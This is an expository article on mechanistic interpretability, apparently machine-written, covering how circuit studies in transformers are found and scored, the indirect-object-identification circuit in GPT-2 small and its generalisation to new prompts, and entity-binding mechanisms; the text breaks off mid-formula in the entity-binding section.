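# Single-circuit case studies and general claims about information routing in transformers

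## Circuits, information routing and the scope of a claim

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of it concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and a good part of that work consists of circuit studies. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation graph (components and the connections between them) that reproduces most of one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) associate the field with explaining how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas earlier work examined why a model had made a particular decision. A circuit study, however, examines one behaviour in one model on one set of prompts. Whether it supports a conclusion about transformers in general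 depends on what a circuit is, how researchers find it and what their scores measure.

### How a transformer moves information

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Many circuit studies describe this process in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its central object is the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every component reads from and adds its output to. The stream starts as the token's vector. An attention layer, made up of several attention heads working in parallel, reads the stream and adds its result. An MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then does the same, and this pair repeats through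 the stack. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability.

If x is the residual stream on entry to an attention layer and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of its heads, the stream on exit is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …. GPT-2 small, an early language model that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks add to its stream. The stream itself does no processing. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still present in layer 9 unless a component in between cancels it, so components in distant layers can interact directly. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same position without interfering.

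MLP blocks process each token position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. This is why accounts of information routing (how a transformer moves information between token positions and layers) focus mostly on heads. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can't move information between positions, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

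An attention head performs two separable operations. It determines which positions to read from, and it determines what to copy from them. For the first, the head computes a query vector at the position it will write to and a key vector at each position it could read from. The dot products of the query and keys are normalised to give attention weights that sum to one. For the second, the head computes a value vector at each source position and multiplies their attention-weighted sum by an output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues write the whole operation as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where the attention pattern A mixes information across positions and the product of the output matrix W_O and the value matrix W_V acts on each position's vector separately. Two heads can therefore read from the same word and copy different information about it, one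 its identity and the other its position. An attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, and Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which interpreting attention patterns alone proved misleading.

This vocabulary comes from Elhage and colleagues' analysis of transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They called their lack of progress on MLP blocks a major weakness of the work. An account of routing based on attention heads may accurately describe how information moves between positions but still omit much of what the model computes at each position.

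The computation graph puts all this into a form that an algorithm can search. Its nodes are components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks unless a study names a finer unit such as the neuron. An edge runs from one component to a later one that can read its output. Every output stays in the stream, so nearly every component connects to every later one and the graph is dense. Its size depends heavily on the choice of node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models they study, but between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes when they treat each MLP neuron as a node. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and single heads both respond to several unrelated things, so it is unclear whether either is the natural unit. A graph of heads and blocks is convenient but may not be the best way to divide the network.

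### From a behaviour to a circuit

Some researchers trace circuits by hand, alternating between locating components and hypothesizing about their roles, while others use an algorithm to select the components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of both procedures, which share an outline.

The researcher chooses a behaviour that the model performs reliably and builds a dataset for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames that a program fills with random names, places and objects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability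 of Language Models* that such a task has no formal specification. The dataset serves as the specification, so a result about indirect object identification is strictly a result about sentences from those templates.

Each clean prompt then needs a corrupted prompt that keeps the form of the sentence but removes the information the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no name as the single plausible answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, warn that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random one, the resulting circuit is for choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

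The researcher also needs a metric to track, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a specified wrong answer. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on the name task, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

Researchers then test for causal effects with activation patching. They run the model on the clean prompt and store every internal activation, run it on the corrupted prompt, and then run it again with one activation swapped in from the other run. If inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run makes the logit difference collapse, the component was necessary in that run. If inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run restores the right answer, the component was sufficient there. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, is broader and takes several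 forms. The simplest is setting the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts removes information that varies between them, such as which name occurred, while keeping the information that a name occurred. Resampling substitutes the activation from another prompt, which is the same as patching.

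A researcher can swap a component's output for everything downstream or, to isolate a single edge, for only one recipient. Testing every edge this way is slow, so automated methods often estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the change in an activation between the corrupted and the clean prompt by the gradient of the metric, averaged over points between the two. In the usual next step, as Rai and colleagues describe it, researchers average each edge's score over all prompts, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target level of performance on held-out prompts, generally at least 80%. This averaging relies on the untested assumption that the model handles all the prompts by the same route.

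### The faithfulness score

To evaluate the result, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much of the behaviour is left. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. In the form that both Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues use, it is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit running with everything else ablated, and ∅ the model with all components ablated. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, and the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between a model with nothing left in it and the intact one. Subtracting m(∅) prevents the circuit from getting credit for a preference that survives even when every component is gone.

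The same formula measures transfer, which is how well a circuit performs on inputs other than those the researcher used to find it. The researcher keeps C fixed and computes all three terms on the new inputs.

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on the metric, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores can also fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two types of garden-path sentence, in which the opening words invite a misreading. One circuit scored 0.20. The other scored 3.48, so its logit difference, measured from the ablated baseline, was about three and a half times the full model's. This circuit probably left out parts that push the other way in the intact model, in which case it describes the model badly even though it performs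 the behaviour strongly. Mueller and colleagues address this ambiguity by splitting faithfulness into two measures, both taken over many circuit sizes. One rewards strong performance, and the other penalises any distance from f = 1 in either direction.

High faithfulness also doesn't show whether the rest of the model could do the same task. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore adds a test of completeness. In the version that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, the metric should fall to about the level of the fully ablated model.

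All these numbers depend on how the researcher ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in an ablation: the granularity of the graph, whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to act on the circuit or its complement. They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same choices. Seemingly minor variations often changed a circuit's score significantly. If one study reports a faithfulness of 0.85 and another reports 0.75, the difference may come from the circuits or from the ablations, so a test of transfer means little unless the ablation stays fixed.

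A more recent objection to the score applies even when the method stays fixed. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to a circuit's components, so a circuit may score well because it works with the replaced signals. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full model's answers on unseen prompts. Among circuits that four discovery algorithms produced for four language-model tasks, a faithfulness score based on the whole output distribution was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. When the researchers restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared, which is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute. In a separate set of circuits, made by editing published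 ones, the wrongly preferred circuit's agreement was lower by an average of 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points under resampling, but by about 25 points on two of the four tasks under zero ablation. The researchers measured agreement by running each circuit with resampled activations, which is itself a form of ablation, so their results can show that the score picks the wrong circuit by that standard but not that either circuit is the mechanism the intact model uses.

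### Local and general claims

If a circuit is faithful under a sensible ablation, the study supports only a local claim, such as that particular heads move the name to the end of the sentence in GPT-2 small on prompts from particular templates. The general claim would be that transformers route information this way. The two claims sound alike, and ordinary usage makes them harder to tell apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that researchers refer to "the IOI circuit" and "the induction circuit" (the latter for a circuit that continues repeated sequences) as though each behaviour had exactly one.

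The local and general claims need different evidence. The local claim is about a single circuit that the researcher has examined. The general claim is about a family of circuits, which should be specified, and the study has examined only one member of it. One example is enough to establish that a transformer can learn to do something in a certain way, but it provides little evidence of how often transformers do. Some general statements about routing need no circuit study because they follow from the architecture, such as the statement that only attention heads carry information between positions. What a trained network has learned to send along those routes is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from case to case.

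A claim can go beyond its evidence in five ways. In the table, a model instance is one trained network, with its own architecture, starting weights and training data.

| Direction | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Model instance, behaviour | Templates, wording, names, length |
| New tasks or circuit types | Model instance | The behaviour |
| New training runs | Architecture, training data, behaviour | Starting weights |
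| New models | Behaviour | Architecture, size or training data |
| New discovery methods | Model instance, behaviour, prompts | The procedure that selects the circuit |

A circuit type here means all circuits for one behaviour, such as induction or factual recall. The five directions of generalisation are independent. A circuit might work on every phrasing of a task in GPT-2 small but have no counterpart in a second copy of GPT-2 small trained from different starting weights, or the reverse. The claim "Transformers route information this way" generalises beyond the evidence in all five directions at once, and evidence for one direction does not make up for missing evidence in the others.

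New prompts can differ slightly or substantially from the original ones. The private test set in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues makes a modest change by using names and objects that do not occur in the public data. A passive sentence or a third person in the story would be a larger change. A new model may have no circuit to compare because it cannot do the task. In the same benchmark, GPT-2 small answers 92% of the name prompts correctly, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems. The much larger Llama-3.1 8B answers 92% of the multiple-choice questions and 96% of the addition problems correctly. Mueller and colleagues add that GPT-2 small may rely on different kinds of mechanisms from larger models trained on more data, which is a concern because much of the circuit literature is based on GPT-2 small.

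New discovery methods are the unusual case because the network stays the same, so two sound methods should ideally find the same circuit. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and a second attribution method, relevance patching, to the same tasks and models. They compared the results by Jaccard overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts found in either. For heads and MLP blocks the overlap was only 0.23, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 37% of their parts. At least some of what a single study reports about a circuit's parts therefore depends on the method, and studies of two models can disagree even if the models don't differ.

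### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images, makes three claims that it calls speculative. The first is that features, defined as directions in the space of a layer's activations, are the basic units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, the universality hypothesis, expresses the hope that local findings will generalise, and says that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues had noticed a couple of simple features, among them detectors for curved lines, in several image networks with different designs, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. They wrote that proper evidence would require characterising several features, showing that those same features (and not merely correlated ones) form in many models, and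 then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

Researchers have strong reasons to want the universality hypothesis to be true. Olah and colleagues compare the study of circuits to cell biology and ask whether anyone would study cells in general if each species had its own unrelated set of organelles. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and, in Olah and colleagues' words, "hope they stop changing every year". The field's aims, according to Sharkey and colleagues, include predicting how models will act in unseen situations and monitoring them for dangerous cognition. Both would take far less work if knowledge of one model carried over to its successor. Olah and colleagues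 thought that circuit research could survive even if the hypothesis failed, and they allowed for intermediate cases in which some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others afresh for each model.

As first stated, the hypothesis covers models and tasks. It doesn't cover other questions researchers now apply it to, such as whether one network uses one circuit for all phrasings of a task, or whether two discovery methods would agree. It also came from work on image networks, which have no attention heads that move information between tokens, so applying it to routing in language models was already an extrapolation. "Analogous" is the term most open to interpretation. Head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no natural counterpart in a model with a different number of layers, so researchers comparing the two have to specify whether "the same circuit" means similar attention patterns, similar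 effects under ablation, or the same sequence of steps carried out by different parts.

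## Indirect object identification: one circuit and new prompts

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a good first test of how far a local finding generalizes. Wang and colleagues described it head by head, and four later groups studied the same behaviour with other prompts or stricter measures. Every study used the same network, so any differences in the results must come from the prompts, the method or what each group counts as "the same circuit".

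### How the circuit picks the name

A simple algorithm can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, implement these steps. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

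The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". Three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Other heads provide the same information in two steps. First, previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) at "went", the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before. Then induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) at the second "John" match the name to that record and attend to "went". Elsewhere, induction heads copy the word they attend to, which continues a repeated sequence. In this circuit, their output indicates where the first "John" is and that the name is repeated.

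The model makes its prediction at the last word, "to", so the information has to travel there. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject, here "John") attend from "to" to the second "John". What they write changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John". Their output carries two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Exchanging the two names in the opening clause, with John still the giver, inverts only the position signal. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Random names in the same positions scramble only the identity signal, and the difference stayed at 2.45. Over all the combinations they tried, the logit difference was close to

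2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted identity signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity.

In the last step, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from "to" to the earlier names and copy what they attend to into the output. They attend mostly to "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads have lowered the attention to "John". To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the representations of many names by each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

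The remaining two classes fit the three steps less neatly. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers matter mainly when the regular ones are missing. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

### What the original claim rested on

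All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the 15 templates, which the researchers filled with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each template has two name orders. In an ABBA prompt, the recipient (A) comes before the giver (B) in the opening clause, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and in a BABA prompt the giver comes first.

The circuit kept 87% of the full model's mean logit difference between the two names when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the other heads and kept each circuit head active only at its assigned position. They left every MLP block running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit leaves out computation the task needs.

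The circuit also failed the hardest test the researchers gave it. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both about equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, nearly as large as the original score. The rest of the network can therefore do a good deal that the circuit leaves out. The researchers limited their claim to the case they studied, but they compared such studies to work on model organisms in biology and expected some of the phenomena to recur elsewhere.

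They also tried one kind of new prompt, adding a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition to tell the names apart, but Wang and colleagues did not analyse how the circuit behaves on these prompts.

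### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 prompts for each of two variants. A DoubleIO prompt mentions the recipient (the indirect object, or IO) twice, by adding "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the gift. A TripleIO prompt adds a further sentence, "Mary sat on a bench." The three-step algorithm gives no answer for either variant, because it drops every repeated name and both names are repeated. The model still does fairly well, with a mean logit difference of 2.12 on DoubleIO prompts, or odds of about 8 to 1 in favor of the right name.

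Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit on these prompts and then searched for a new circuit for each variant. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | New circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
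| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit stays accurate as the model's accuracy falls, and on TripleIO prompts its logit difference is more than twice the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's apparent advantage to the ablation and called the effect S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the giver.

Only the giver's name occurs twice in the original prompts, so the published circuit includes paths into the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". A DoubleIO prompt also has a second "Mary", but evaluating the circuit involves ablating every path outside it, including the paths from that word. The detection heads then receive evidence of only one repeated name, the S-inhibition heads lower attention to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". In effect, the ablation determines which name the circuit suppresses. In the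 intact model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to the second "John" more than twice as strongly.

So the high scores on new prompts are an artefact, and the real evidence of generalisation comes from the new circuits. The researchers found these by path patching, the form of activation patching used to find the original circuit, which changes a head's output only along chosen paths. They found the same 26 heads for both variants. The original circuit has 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 that carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds 10 more from the third. The added edges lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well, so the circuit does worse at the task and matches the model more closely.

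Part of this search started from the original circuit and restored paths to it, which favours finding that the circuit is reused. However, the path patching covered every head in the model, and the researchers found none outside the circuit with a direct effect large enough to add. The new circuits still miss over a fifth of the model's logit difference. Both prompt variants keep the original sentence style and insert one or two short sentences, so they test extra mentions of a name but not constructions such as the passive.

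It is only partly clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model and the DoubleIO circuit both do better when the recipient's name comes first, although name order plays no role in the three-step algorithm. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attends mainly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues think the choice is probably made there.

### One circuit for each prompt

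The main finding of Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also concerns name order. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts.

Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. For each attention head, it looks for what made the head attend to a particular token. It first uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix that combines the head's queries and keys into pairs of directions. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ then removes the most influential signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the procedure repeats for the heads that sent them. The method needs only one ordinary run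 of the model and no corrupted prompts.

Franco and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each combination of the 15 original templates and two name orders, 3,000 in all, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They then clustered the circuits, using one minus Jaccard overlap as the distance between them. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear grouping by wording within either. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more than name order. Because the prompts use the templates behind the original circuit, the variation was already present in the data that Wang and colleagues averaged over.

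To see what separates the clusters, the researchers compared one representative circuit from each. The two circuits shared many signals, but head 9.9, a name mover in both, received very different input. At the final "to", its incoming signals in the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. In the ABBA prompt, the recipient comes first, and the signals that identify it have vaguer labels about structure and repetition.

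Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive, since one language model wrote them and, in the large-scale evaluation, another graded them. The signals may differ less from the original account than they seem to. Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal by exchanging the names, which turns an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt. This was enough to reverse the model's preference, so the S-inhibition heads must send the name movers something different for each name order. A single mechanism that passes on one of two values, roughly "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second", could produce the negative similarity. It would explain less well why the signals on the other side, at the recipient's name, were close to unrelated in the two circuits. Whether GPT-2 small has two mechanisms here or one mechanism with two settings remains open.

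The number of clusters also depends on the unit of comparison. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, but 658,944 possible combinations of an edge and a direction. Franco and colleagues found sharper clusters when they compared these combinations than when they compared only heads and MLP blocks. Clustering shows which parts the circuits share, but testing transfer would require running a circuit from ABBA prompts on BABA prompts and measuring how much of the behaviour remained.

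### Inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree

A circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on particular sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such cases by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs, taking the activations outside the circuit from the corrupted prompt. For each pair they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, which is zero when the two probability distributions are the same and grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the model.

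The mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. If these figures are in natural-log units, as is usual, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the model's favoured tokens about 1/170 of the probability that the model gives them. The researchers ran the same test on a circuit for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. The maximum divergence for that circuit was 5.31, close to the mean for the name circuit.

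Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This explanation is plausible but speculative. Their data contained only eight objects, so other objects might produce equally bad results.

The large average divergence covers the whole vocabulary, whereas the original metric compared two names, so a circuit could rank Mary above John correctly and still give poor probabilities to every other word. The corrupted prompts could also mention a different place and object from the clean ones. Wang and colleagues had instead ablated with averages over sentences from the same template, which don't carry information from one particular unrelated sentence. The researchers argue that the activations of irrelevant components shouldn't matter, whatever their source. That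 is fair if the circuit is meant to explain the model's full output on these sentences, but the original claim was narrower.

A test that compares only the two names avoids this difficulty. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 prompts, and they ran the published circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. Error rates vary widely between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on this task, a difference that must come from the prompts or the scoring.

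Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right. On the prompts the model got wrong, the circuit agreed with it only 15.2% of the time. There are two possible answers, so the circuit gave the correct name on the other 84.8%. Models often make mistakes when their margin between the answers is narrow, and a small disturbance could reverse those answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also matched the errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. Agreement was 94.9% on the matched correct answers and 14.8% on the errors, so narrow margins explain little of the gap.

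The choice of ablation explains more of the circuit's failure to reproduce errors. When the ablation used activations from other prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Under mean ablation, circuits from three automated methods also missed most of the errors. They reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7%, and the best of them needed 6,498 edges.

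An automated search for the missing parts added 63 rules to the circuit, each of which restores one head at one kind of token position. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points, but by 0.85 points in a further check on 5,200 prompts. Random additions of similar structure reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, and shifting the output towards the giver's name reproduced 20.4%. The improvement therefore depends on which parts the search restored.

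Most of the recovered errors pass through heads that were already in the circuit. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". The extended circuit reproduced 137 such errors that the original had missed. For 120 of them, Zhang and colleagues could make the original circuit fail in the same way by changing only what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The object word was a common cause of the errors. When they replaced the information that the added heads read from it with information from the word "snack", this corrected 107 of the 137 errors. Holding the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed during the replacement undid 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence runs through these heads. Together with the kisses and necklaces, this is fairly strong evidence that the object affects a choice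 that the three-step algorithm bases only on names.

### Whether the results conflict

The sharpest apparent conflict is between Nainani and colleagues, who found one set of heads reused across prompts, and Franco and colleagues, who found different circuits for the two name orders. Both findings can be true of the same network because Nainani's group compared heads and the edges between them, averaged over prompts, while Franco's group compared the directions along which heads communicate on single prompts. Head 9.9 appears in every circuit that either group describes, but its input changes.

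For the average preference between the two names, the claim that GPT-2 small uses the same heads has held up on every variant tested so far. It holds less well for the errors, because the extension that recovers them includes heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which act on the recipient's name and are not among the original 26.

Whether the model follows the same algorithm on all these prompts depends on how precisely one states the algorithm. A rule that drops every repeated name fails on DoubleIO prompts. In a looser version, early heads mark repeated names, S-inhibition heads lower the attention to them, and name movers copy whatever still gets the most attention. This version fits the results on all the prompts because it predicts less. It can't predict which name the model will choose when both occur twice, and it allows for influences such as name order and the object without specifying their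 effects.

The circuit does not behave like the model on every input. The isolated circuit does better than the model on the DoubleIO prompts and on most of the prompts where the model errs, apparently because ablation removes inputs that would pull the circuit towards the wrong name. The average score barely reflects this difference, since the model errs on less than 1% of the prompts. Using the published circuit under mean ablation to predict when GPT-2 small will name the wrong person would miss about 85% of the cases.

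## Entity binding: several mechanisms within one task

On new prompts, GPT-2 small still used mostly the same heads in the indirect-object circuit, although those heads received different inputs. For entity binding, however, testing new prompts led researchers to revise their explanation of the mechanism.

Entity binding means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. A typical prompt includes "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and ends with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". The pairings differ in every prompt, so the model has to get them from the text rather than from what it learned in training.

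### Two accounts with a single mechanism

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. The representation of an item e in the k-th pair is then a sum, f(e) + b(k), where f(e) says what the item is and b(k) is the tag. To answer a question about one member, the model looks for the item with the matching tag.

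They tested this on LLaMA-30B, with prompts in which two people live in the capitals of two countries. The model answered correctly at least 99% of the time. When they swapped the two countries' tags by adding and subtracting the difference between them, accuracy fell to 3% or less, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. On capitals prompts with three people, tags estimated from sentences about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% by chance.

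Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and suggested that interpretability results might transfer between large models. But they also found that in a multiple-choice task, an instruction-tuned model stored each answer's label directly with the answer text, without a shared tag.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave a similarly simple account in their circuit study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They used path patching on Llama-7B with lists of seven boxes and found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group collects information at the earlier mention of the queried box, and another brings it to the box's label in the question. A third group moves it to the last token, where the remaining heads use it to attend to the right object and copy that object. They concluded that this information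 is the position of the queried item in the list.

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. The circuit scored 1.00 because both answered 66% of the prompts correctly, though not necessarily the same ones. The researchers also left all the MLP blocks running. The same heads scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.88 in three versions of the model fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic. This is a mild test of generality because all three started from Llama-7B's weights. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic versions directly, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original.

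### Three mechanisms in longer lists

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested the positional account on lists of up to 20 clauses and found that it fails in the middle of long lists. They describe three mechanisms, which differ in what the model stores at the last token before it retrieves the answer.

The positional mechanism stores the number of the clause. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", the model finds that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the person from that clause.

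The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the item stored with that word, so for "What does Tim love?", the model looks for the item that belongs with Tim. This can work because "tea" comes after "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", so the model can record at "tea" that it goes with Tim.

The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, and questions such as "Who loves tea?" require it. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so no information about tea can reach the earlier word "Tim". Instead, the model copies a pointer to Tim forward to "tea". The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

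On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts that distinguish them. The first prompt lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The second lists "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If the stream holds a clause number, the model should now answer "jam", from the second clause of the first prompt. If it holds the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

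In Gemma-2-2B with 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. When it pointed to a middle clause, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring clauses, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. For these middle clauses, a sharper signal came mainly from the reflexive mechanism when the requested item was first in its clause, from the lexical mechanism when it was last, and from both when it was in between.

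A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. Patching in a pointer to "cod" should not make the model output "cod", because the first prompt has no "cod" to point to. Patching at the usual layer gave this result. Patching one layer later did make the model output "cod", so by then the residual stream held the answer itself.

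To measure the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the candidate answer in clause i:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

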